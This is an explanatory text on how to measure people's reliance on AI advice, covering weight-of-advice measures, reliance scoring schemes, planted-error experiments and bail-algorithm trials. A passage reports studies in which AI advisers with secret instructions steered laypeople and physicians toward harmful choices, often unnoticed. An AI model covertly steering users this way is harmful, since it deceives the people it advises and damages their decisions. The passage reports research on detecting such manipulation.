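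The choice between these methods can change the finding. Rebholz reanalysed data from a 2019 paper by Logg, Minson and Moore, which reported that people prefer advice from algorithms to advice from humans, as did Himmelstein and Budescu. The regression showed this preference in laypeople but not in experts. In the two-stage model, both groups were more likely to adopt advice outright if it came from an algorithm. In other data the methods agree. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had pathologists assess cases alone and then with AI. The average ratio was 0.51, excluding cases that would have required dividing by zero, and a mixed-effects regression likewise gave the AI's advice only slightly less weight than the pathologist's own first assessment. The AI pulled their answers towards its own whether that would improve them or make them worse.

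Every version of the weight includes the whole change between the first and final answers as an effect of the advice, but people also change their minds when they simply look again. To separate the two effects, a tester needs a control group that answers twice and gets no advice in between.

### When the question changes the answer

When people have to answer first, they commit to a view before seeing the AI's proposal. In ordinary work, the proposal is often on the screen from the start. If committing first changes how people treat the proposal, that is reactivity, which means that measuring a behaviour changes it.

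Asking people to answer first may change how they behave, which is a particular worry because designers use the same step for that purpose. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) lists it among several ways of forcing people to think before they rely on an AI, along with making them wait 30 seconds for the recommendation. The paper also notes that researchers report anchoring, or staying too close to the first number or answer seen, more often when the AI goes first. If so, a hospital that measures reliance by asking its doctors to answer first will find less reliance than there is on a normal day.

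The effect may also be the opposite. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), which had 130 participants, people who had to try a problem alone before using generative AI sent it more prompts than people who had it throughout. They also did better than that group and a group with no AI. In a trial with heart sounds, however, answering first did not help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* leaves open whether its protocol will reduce harmful reliance or make accountants stick to a wrong first answer.

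People who know that advice is coming may also put less effort into their first answer or be more willing to change it. *Advanced Statistical Modeling of Ecological Constraints in Information Sampling and Utilization* (2023), a dissertation by Rebholz, found that people gave advice slightly more weight when they had expected it, in a comparison where the expectation varied from case to case.

First answers also stop being independent of the advisor as a session goes on. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025), students estimated the distances between European capitals. Advice about one pair of cities improved their first answers about other pairs, especially when the advice was good. This is useful for training, but it means that the twentieth "unaided" answer in a test partly reflects earlier advice. If a doctor's first answers move closer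 to her AI's, that could be because she has learned to think like it. Answers collected before the AI is introduced, or from a group that never sees its advice, would give a cleaner baseline.

A tester can measure reactivity by randomly assigning people to answer first or to see the AI's proposal first, then comparing their final decisions on similar cases. *Beyond AI advice* reuses data from an experiment on predicting rearrest that included both groups. If 90 per cent of final decisions match the AI's proposal among people who see it first, and 80 per cent among people who answer first, then asking for a first answer has lowered agreement by 10 percentage points. The switch fraction among people who answer first would then be a poor guide to how people decide when they see the proposal first.

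### Keeping the two answers apart

*Beyond AI advice*, by Berger, Analytis, Satopää and Kurvers, examines an arrangement in which people never revise their first answer. A person and an AI assess the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

The four researchers tested this on 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos, misleading headlines, online reviews and rearrest. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged the case unaided, and worked out what each group would have decided. They compared the results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice in the usual way. Separate assessment was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points,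 and by 4.45 points overall.

The gain came from cases where the AI and the first person disagreed. In about 21 of every 100 cases the AI was right and the person wrong, and in about 13 the reverse was true. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time, while an independent tiebreaker reached that answer 71 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their correct answer 80 per cent of the time, while the tiebreaker reached the correct answer 47 per cent of the time. Per 100 cases, the tiebreaker therefore settled about 21 of these disagreements correctly, and the advised person between 17 and 18.

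This result depends on the AI usually being right, as it was in 77 per cent of the cases. Where it was wrong, separate assessment was almost 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. An institution that keeps people involved mainly to catch the AI's mistakes would therefore catch fewer of them with separate assessment.

The mistakes get through because people and machines often find the same cases hard. Take reviewer A from the earlier example, who is right 80 per cent of the time, with an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time and a tiebreaker as good as A. If all their errors were independent, the accuracy would be

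0.8 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.928

The three terms cover the cases where both A and the AI are right, only A is right, and only the AI is right. On those assumptions, the tiebreaker would reject a wrong AI answer 80 per cent of the time, but the figure in the real data is 47 per cent, no better than a coin toss.

Separate assessment is useful for observing people because neither person has seen the AI's answer. The record shows what each of them thought, and when the first person agrees with the AI, it can't be deference. But the method can't show how people treat proposals, because nobody gets one. The two-person version has also only been calculated from existing datasets so far. The people in them didn't know that they were breaking a tie or that someone else would catch their mistakes, and knowing either could change how carefully they work. In the data on rearrest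 and on fake videos, the people who got the AI's advice had also answered before seeing it, so for those tasks the two-person version hasn't been compared with work in which the proposal comes first.

The main drawback is the extra labour. The first person has to assess every case without help, and a tiebreaker was needed in between a fifth and a half of cases, depending on the dataset. Accuracy also depends heavily on the tiebreaker's skill. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the weakest third of people were 17 points more accurate with a tiebreaker from the strongest third than with AI advice. With a tiebreaker from the weakest third, people at every level did slightly worse than with AI advice. Berger and colleagues suggest keeping senior staff for the ties, so that a hospital's most experienced doctors would see only the cases on which a junior colleague and the AI disagree.

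## Scoring the use of advice when the right answer is known

Someone who switches to the AI's answer in 40 per cent of disagreements may be using it well or badly, depending on which 40 per cent. A tester with ground truth can find out by marking the first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer as right or wrong in each case. That gives eight possible combinations, and researchers label them in three different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, set the three schemes side by side:

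| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Plain scheme | Relative scheme | Dominance scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
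| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

### Three sets of labels

The plain scheme compares only the advice with the final answer. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, rejecting right advice is under-reliance, and everything else is appropriate. A tester can use it even without recording what people would answer before seeing the advice, but it counts some mistakes that the AI did not cause as over-reliance. For example, a radiologist who already thinks a scan is clear when the AI wrongly agrees would have made the same mistake alone.

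Schemmer and colleagues proposed the relative scheme in 2023 to deal with this problem. They count only the cases where either the first answer or the advice is right, but not both, and calculate two rates:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept}}{\text{cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

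In the data that Berger and colleagues pooled for *Beyond AI advice*, relative AI reliance was 0.34 and relative self-reliance 0.80.

The two numbers have to be read together. Someone who never switches scores 0 and 1, someone who always switches scores 1 and 0, and someone who switches in a random 30 per cent of disagreements scores 0.3 and 0.7. Each pair adds up to 1, so only a sum above 1 indicates that a person can tell good advice from bad. In Berger and colleagues' data the sum is 1.14, so people could tell the difference, but not very well.

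Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) introduced the dominance scheme in *AI Shall Have No Dominion* and tried it on four medical case studies. The scheme keeps all eight combinations and measures whether the AI's influence did good or harm. It therefore includes the odd case where a doctor has the right answer, the AI confirms it, and the doctor then abandons it. But its labels can be confusing. "Over-reliance" here only means that the AI's answer replaced the person's, which can be beneficial, while in the plain scheme over-reliance is always a mistake. Anyone who reads that an AI tool "increased over-reliance" has to check which scheme the researchers used.

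A follow-up paper, *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), adds further measures of influence because agreement scores had missed some of it. The AI had the most influence on decisions about X-rays. In decisions about MRI scans, people tended to keep their first answers, which limited how much the AI could help.

Researchers have not agreed on a measure of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis searched for studies that assessed it from people's behaviour, and kept 22 of 729 search results. Ten used the plain scheme, ten the relative one and two the dominance one. The most common measure, in 16 studies, was the accuracy of the final decisions, which can't show whether the person used the advice well. In 20 studies people answered before they saw the advice, so the findings come mostly from a procedure that may change how people treat advice. In seven, the researchers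 simulated the AI. Twenty studies used novices, often crowd workers, so there is much more evidence about how members of the public use advice on unfamiliar tasks than about how doctors or lawyers use it in their own field.

### Accepting more advice or choosing it better

One of these scores can improve just because people accept more advice in general. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was higher, and relative self-reliance lower, when the AI's explanations included examples than when they only pointed to features of the case. Both effects could be tiny or large, since the confidence intervals ran from under 1 per cent to 33 per cent for the first and to 20 per cent for the second. Examples may simply have made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer, whether or not it was right, so the first result alone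 does not show that examples helped.

The same thing can happen in the plain scheme. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations had no measurable effect on people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

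Appropriate reliance could still rise because 75 per cent of the advice was right. If people accept *d* percentage points more of all advice, right and wrong alike, the share of cases with appropriate reliance changes by

0.75*d* − 0.25*d* = 0.5*d*

Accepting all advice, right or wrong, 4 percentage points more often therefore raises the score by 2 points. If the AI were right only 25 per cent of the time, the same change would lower the score by 2 points. Testers should always report separately what people did with right advice and with wrong advice.

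### Comparing people with the best they could have done

Guo and colleagues object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictions. Suppose someone disagrees with an AI about 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right about 80 of them. The person accepts 90 per cent of the advice at random, taking 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. They also reject 2 wrong answers, so they are right in 74 cases. They would have been right in 80 if they had always followed the AI, so they seem to rely on it too little. Yet 18 of their 26 mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, so they also seem to rely on it too much.

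The way out is to separate how much advice people accept from which advice they accept. Guo and colleagues do this by comparing a person's actual score, *B*, with three others. The baseline, *R*<sub>∅</sub>, is the score from always following the AI or always keeping the first answer, whichever is better. The benchmark, *R*, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better one every time. The last score, *R*<sup>m</sup>, is the best that this ideal decision-maker could do if forced to accept as much advice as the real person did. Two losses follow, both measured as shares of the possible gain over the baseline:

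$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$$

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 scans, each of which either shows a fracture or doesn't. Fifty of the images are sharp, and on those the AI is right 90 per cent of the time. The other 50 are blurred, and on those it is right 30 per cent of the time. The doctor can see which images are blurred, but within each group she can't tell which of the AI's readings are wrong. She accepts 45 readings of sharp images and 25 of blurred ones. On average, the number she gets right is

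45 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.3 + 25 × 0.7 = 66

| Way of deciding | Accepted, sharp | Accepted, blurred | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the first answer | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Always follow the AI (baseline) | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| What the doctor did | 45 | 25 | 66 |
| Best possible with 70 acceptances | 50 | 20 | 72 |
| Ideal use (benchmark) | 50 | 0 | 80 |

She could have gained at most 20 right answers over the baseline. She lost 8 of these, or 0.4 of the possible gain, by accepting 70 readings when 50 would have been best. She lost another 6, or 0.3, through her choice of which 70 to accept, since she turned down 5 readings of sharp images while accepting 25 of blurred ones. She achieved the remaining 6, or 0.3.

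The hospital can use the split to decide what to do next. If it only told the doctor to accept fewer readings, she might accept just 25 sharp and 25 blurred ones. Her reliance level would then be ideal, but she would get only 50 right, fewer than if she had always followed the AI. Teaching her to distrust the AI on blurred images would reduce both losses. The two losses also have to be read together. A doctor who accepts all 100 readings without looking has a discrimination loss of zero, because she makes no choice about which ones to accept, but her reliance loss is 1.

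The relative scheme would give a misleading picture of the first doctor. She accepted 48 of the AI's 60 right readings and rejected 18 of its 40 wrong ones, so her relative AI reliance is 0.80 and her relative self-reliance is 0.45. Ideal use would give 0.75 and about 0.88, so she scores above the ideal on the first measure. The plain scheme would count 5 cases of over-reliance and 15 of under-reliance even for the ideal doctor, although nobody could have avoided those mistakes by checking whether the image was blurred.

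Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three older experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the people that always following it was nearly as good as ideal use, so the experiment could hardly have shown any benefit from human judgement. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school entrance test with an AI about as accurate as they were. They did better than the baseline but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on it more than was ideal, but this explained very little of the shortfall. Most of it came from people misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

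That finding depends on what the analyst thinks people could have noticed. In many experiments every case is different, and an analyst who treats each one as its own type gives the ideal decision-maker perfect hindsight. In the fracture example, the benchmark would rise from 80 to 100, and the best score with 70 acceptances would rise from 72 to 90. The doctor's losses would change from 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.25 and 0.6, so her main problem would seem to be telling good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues used the hindsight benchmark for their main results, as an upper bound. They then grouped similar cases, which gives a lower bound, and reached the same conclusions.

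### Planting errors

All these scores need enough wrong advice to analyse, and a good AI gives little of it, so a tester can plant errors. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier testing, but had edited its advice to be right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, then 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent. Half the participants classified each sound before they saw the advice, and half saw the advice first.

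Accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Participants did worse than the AI alone in the first block. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided people. Schlicker and colleagues point out that an institution can define successful oversight as beating the AI or as doing at least as well as unaided people. Their participants failed by the first definition when the AI was good and by the second when it was bad.

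In the last block, all the advice was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy equalled the share of advice that participants rejected. Their accuracy of 58 per cent therefore means that they accepted 42 per cent of the advice. Someone who had noticed that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100 per cent by reversing its advice. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

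In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. The first group's initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell as the AI got worse, which helps to explain the difference. The researchers tentatively suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent AI began to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

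In the last block, the researchers also deliberately paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, so they can't say how much of the results there came from the wrong advice and how much from the mismatch. The mismatch alone probably didn't make the sounds much harder to classify, because people's first answers, given with the same mismatched pictures, got no worse. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may also have affected the results. Few real systems go from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases.

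Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave some AI advisers a hidden aim instead of planting individual errors in their advice. Their preprint, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, reports the experiment with 233 people that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in September 2026. In each scenario, the researchers designed one option to be the best and three to be worse, such as a product that does not exist or one that makes the buyer dependent on it. One adviser was neutral, another had secret instructions to promote one of the worse options, and a third had the same aim plus a set of manipulation tactics. According to Nonalgorithmic, the secret instructions offered the adviser 100 points if the user chose the promoted option, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one.

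In the financial scenarios, people moved to a worse option in about 60 per cent of cases with either biased adviser, compared with 28 or 36 per cent with the neutral adviser (the preprint gives both figures). In the emotional scenarios, they did so in about 42 per cent of cases with the biased advisers and about 13 per cent with the neutral one. The tactics did not reliably add to the effect. The neutral group is essential because people sometimes change their minds for the worse after talking something over, even when the adviser has no hidden aim. Without that group, a tester would have attributed the whole 60 per cent to the bias.

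Reports of such results also need to distinguish odds from frequency. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) reported that people chose the worse options "about five to eight times more often", but that range describes the odds. In the emotional scenarios, the share of people who moved to a worse option rose from 13 to 42 per cent, which is about three times the share but about five times the odds.

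The right answer is clearer in some of these scenarios than in others. Buying a product that does not exist is clearly a mistake, but in the emotional scenarios Sabour and colleagues counted venting about a problem as a harmful choice, which some people would dispute. The decisions were also hypothetical, and the participants were not professionals working in their own field.

Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, ran a similar test on 225 physicians with expertise in neurocritical care, using anonymised cases from that field. Each physician worked with the same model under two sets of secret instructions, one to steer towards the correct options and one to steer towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful. Physicians made harmful decisions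 at 2 per cent of the targeted decision points with the helpful version and at 49 per cent with the harmful one. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it.

The 47-point gap is larger than the harm a hidden aim would do compared with physicians working alone, because the helpful version also steered their decisions. To measure that harm, the tester would need a third condition in which physicians decide the same cases without AI.

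### Errors the AI makes by itself

Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones, so tests with an AI's own mistakes are a useful check. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for courts that decide debt claims when the defendant has not responded. It checks whether a claim meets seven legal requirements and quotes the passages in the file that support each recommendation. In an experiment, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. Three trained research assistants had independently labelled every case, and the majority label was taken as the right answer.

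Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88 per cent without the assistant, 94 per cent with it, and 93 per cent for the assistant alone. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the baseline is always following the assistant, and the students beat it by about one point, which could be chance. The students corrected most of the 7 per cent that the assistant got wrong, so to finish only one point ahead they must also have rejected a fair number of its correct recommendations.

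Because the students gave no first answers, Worledge and colleagues estimated over-reliance by counting the mistakes that students with the assistant accepted in cases that students without it got right. They found only a few such mistakes for each requirement. Because this method compares groups, it can't show that a particular student relied too much on the AI.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many of the rare defective files students caught. Claimants who have bought a debt must prove each change of ownership since the original lender wrote it off. This proof was defective in 6 of the 204 reviews, and students found half of the defects both with and without the assistant. Their accuracy on this requirement still rose from 88 to 93 per cent with the assistant, because they raised fewer false alarms. Someone who passed every file unread would have been 97 per cent accurate and found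 no defects. When errors are rare, testers have to report both how many errors people caught and how many sound cases they wrongly rejected.

### What can produce a good score

A person who accepts right advice more often than wrong advice, by more than chance would explain, can tell the two apart in cases like those in the test, whether by understanding the cases or by knowing the AI's habits. In the fracture example, a doctor could make ideal use of the AI without examining any sharp images, because she would accept its reading of them anyway. She would be deferring to the AI, which is also the best policy open to her. If a software update then made the AI unreliable on sharp images, she would have no reason to change her policy, and the hospital would have had no warning of this from her good score. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who had simply followed the AI would have done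 well in the first block and got everything wrong in the last.

How often the advice is wrong in the test also matters. Someone who sees wrong advice in half the cases has more reason to look closely than someone who sees it in one case in a hundred, so a test full of errors is likely to overstate the share of errors that people would catch in ordinary work. A test with a realistic error rate needs far more cases. If 1 per cent of the advice is wrong, a tester needs about 3,000 cases to see how people respond to 30 errors.

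Right-or-wrong scoring also leaves out people who decline to answer. A doctor who orders another test because she isn't sure may be showing better judgement than one who guesses correctly. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, report that people with access to deliberately wrong AI advice answered more questions than people without it, but were correct about a third as often and were nearly twice as confident. If everyone had been forced to answer, the scores would have shown the loss of accuracy but not the drop in people's willingness to withhold an answer. To measure that, the tester has to allow "I don't know" and decide how many points it earns relative to right and wrong answers.

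That is a decision about values, and so is counting all mistakes equally. If missing a fracture is ten times as bad as treating a healthy arm, the ideal doctor will sometimes reject an AI's "no fracture" even when it is probably right. Guo and colleagues' framework can handle this because it uses payoffs and doesn't just count right answers, but the tester has to supply the payoffs. The score then shows how well the doctor served the tester's priorities, and working out those priorities was the part that required judgement in Agrawal and colleagues' sense.

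Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that over-reliance and under-reliance are defined only for decisions that have ground truth. An analyst who adopts the agent's choice between two defensible measures of farm productivity has not accepted wrong advice, even if she barely thought about it. A bail decision may have a right answer, but it cannot be observed when the judge sets cash bail.

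## Measuring the human contribution when the decision hides the outcome

A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid the loan, and a court that sets cash bail never learns how the arrestee would have behaved on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decision-maker's choices determine which cases get a "label", the outcome that would show whether the decision was right.

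| What the arrestee would do on a signature bond | Judge chooses a signature bond | Judge sets cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Not offend | Correct, and the court finds out | Needless bail, and nobody finds out |
| Offend | Missed offender, and the court finds out | Correct, but nobody finds out |

The court can count people who offend after getting signature bonds, but it can't count people who were given cash bail needlessly. A judge who set cash bail for everyone would have no recorded errors, so a tester who scored only the visible cases would reward severity. With signature bonds, the people given cash bail might have behaved differently from others with the same risk score. As *Man and machine* explains, judges also act on things that the data leave out, so the two groups may differ in ways that the score doesn't capture.

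### Why the difference can be known when the error rates cannot

In the Dane County trial, the formula produced a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in randomly selected cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that this randomization is enough to measure how seeing the recommendation changed the judge's error rate, even though nobody can calculate the error rate itself, with or without the recommendation.

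An arrestee who would not offend on a signature bond gets either a signature bond, in which case the court later sees that they did not offend, or needless cash bail. The number of needless bail decisions is therefore the number of such arrestees minus the number of them who got a signature bond. Nobody knows how many such arrestees there are, but because recommendations were assigned to hearings at random, their share should be the same with and without a recommendation, apart from sampling error. That unknown share cancels when we subtract one group's rate of needless bail from the other's.

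Let *N* be the share of arrestees who would not offend on a signature bond, *T* the share who got a signature bond and did not offend, and *F* the share who got needless bail. The subscript is 1 for hearings where the judge saw the recommendation and 0 for those where the judge did not.

$$F_1 - F_0 = (N - T_1) - (N - T_0) = T_0 - T_1$$

The court can count both quantities on the right. It can also count the share of missed offenders, *M*, so the change in the total error rate is

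$$(M_1 - M_0) + (T_0 - T_1)$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 hearings in each group:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 550 | 540 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 150 | 140 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 |

For every 1,000 arrestees, the recommendation reduced missed offenders by 10 and increased needless bail by 10, so the total number of errors stayed the same. Needless bail rose from 50 to 60 if 600 of the 1,000 would not offend, or from 250 to 260 if 800 would not. The court can't tell which of these is true, but the increase is 10 either way.

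The tester has to choose how much weight to give each kind of error, as with the payoffs in the fracture example. In the bail example, the recommendation helped if needless bail is half as bad as a missed offender, and did harm if it is twice as bad.

The cancellation works only if the recommendation affects the arrestee's behaviour solely through the judge's decision. If a judge told an arrestee that the formula classified her as high risk, and this changed how she behaved, the share who would not offend might no longer be the same in both groups. The recommendation in one hearing must also not affect what the judge does in another, which is harder to guarantee.

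If an arrestee would offend whichever decision the judge made, the measure still counts cash bail as correct.

### How much agreement is there without the recommendation?

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 hearings. Their counts give the following percentages:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 hearings) | Judge saw it (948 hearings) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the formula | 69.9% | 75.5% |
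| Cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

An auditor who had only the right-hand column might take an agreement rate of 75.5 per cent as a sign of deference. But the judge agreed with the formula 69.9 per cent of the time without seeing what it recommended, so most of this agreement needs another explanation. Much of it would arise by chance, since both the judge and the formula favoured signature bonds in most cases. If their decisions had been completely unrelated, they would still have agreed in about 57 per cent of hearings:

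0.748 × 0.635 + 0.252 × 0.365 = 0.567

The rest of the agreement in the left-hand column probably comes from responding to the same facts, such as a long criminal record.

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The acceptance rate was therefore about 19 per cent, since agreement could have risen by at most 30.1 points. Part of the increase may have come from information the judge had overlooked rather than from deference, as with the loan officer and the missed debt.

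The recommendation changed who got cash bail but hardly changed how many people did. The decisions did not become detectably more accurate, as missed offenders, needless bail and total errors all stayed about the same for men and women and for white and non-white arrestees.

These data cover only about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise the full trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. They also found modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among arrestees who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the court had the recommendation and 58 per cent when it did not. Yet the share of arrestees charged with new criminal activity was almost the same, at 28 and 27 per cent. The recommendation also did not change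 missed court dates or days in jail.

Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the formula did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well, since arrestees with quite different scores missed court at similar rates. Second, they estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect forecaster could have prevented little crime by choosing between the two. A tester who looked only at crime rates might then conclude that the judges had no skill, when their decisions simply had little effect on crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it is based on how well the judge sorted people rather than on what the bail achieved.

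The prosecution and defence lawyers saw the recommendation when the judge did. The trial therefore measures the effect of giving it to all of them, and some of the shift may have come from what the lawyers argued.

### Would the formula have done better alone?

To measure what the judge contributed, we also want to know what would have happened if the formula had decided every case. The formula did not decide any of the hearings in the trial. We have its recommendation for every case, but we sometimes lack the outcome that following it would have produced.

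When the judge and the formula chose the same thing, they were both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. The judge did not see the formula's recommendation in 943 hearings. In 195 of them, the judge chose a signature bond and the formula recommended cash bail, and the arrestee's later behaviour shows which was right. In another 89, the judge set cash bail and the formula recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows what those arrestees would have done under a signature bond. The formula could have been right about all 89 or none, so the difference between its total errors and the judge's could vary by 178, or 19 percentage points. A larger trial would not remove this range because the same kind of outcome would still be missing.

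The hearings where the judge saw the recommendation help to narrow the range. In those hearings, the judge set cash bail less often when the formula recommended a signature bond, so the court learned how more of these people behaved. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could combine the evidence from both.

Even with this uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the formula alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. It recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of hearings, while the judge set it in about 25 per cent. In the published version, they also tried different weights for the two kinds of error, using new crimes as the outcome. The unaided judge was clearly better than the formula if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed offender. With lower weights on needless bail, the comparison was inconclusive,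 and the formula was not clearly better at any weight from 0.01 to 100.

They made the same comparison with Llama 3, a language model that is old by 2026 standards, and it was also harsher than the judge. It had only the formula's inputs, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model with the whole file would do.

The judge might still have benefited from seeing the formula's recommendation in some cases. The best simple rule that Ben-Michael and colleagues found would show it only for arrestees with fairly high scores and a warning flag for violence. That rule would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation.

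### Comparing judges with the algorithm and with one another

When a court already shows recommendations to every judge, there are no unaided hearings to compare with aided ones. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) instead uses differences between judges, drawing on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18 per cent of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

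The researchers wanted to know whether the judges' discretion led to better decisions than the algorithm would have made. A strict judge may override the algorithm just because she wants to release fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared the people she released with the 80 per cent who had the lowest risk scores. The better set of choices is the one with less misconduct, meaning missed court dates and arrests for new crimes.

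The selective labels problem recurs here because judges detained some people whom the algorithm would have released, so the data don't show how those people would have behaved. No judge released everyone, but some released over 95 per cent of defendants, and the court assigned cases by rota, so each judge got a roughly similar mix. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points and extended it to 100 per cent, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent if the court released everyone. They did the same for people with risk scores below various cut-offs to estimate how the algorithm would do at different release rates.

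An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 per cent of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, although the margin of error is nearly 28 points either way. A judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

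The better judges did not override the algorithm significantly more or less often than the others, so override rates would not have identified them. The worse judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

These findings depend on stronger assumptions than a randomised trial needs. The assignment of cases to judges must be as good as random, the judges' only aim must be to avoid misconduct, and the line must still hold at a release rate of 100 per cent, even though no judge releases everyone. Without the comparison between judges, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent of judges being worse than the algorithm.

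The estimated misconduct rate among detained defendants depends heavily on the line. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those misbehaved. If releasing everyone would give a rate of 14.7 per cent, then only about 9 per cent of the people the judges detained would have misbehaved, so the judges detained people who were on average safer than those they released. But the margin of error on the 14.7 per cent allows anything from 0 to about 20 per cent for the detained group, so this conclusion is less secure than the 90 per cent figure. In a more cautious analysis, Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the worst and best cases beyond that. They still found that at least 87 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

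The assumption about aims is reasonable in that city because the law requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results also barely changed when the researchers gave more weight to more harmful crimes. At sentencing, where judges may also consider punishment and the seriousness of the crime, a higher rate of reoffending would not show that a judge had decided badly.

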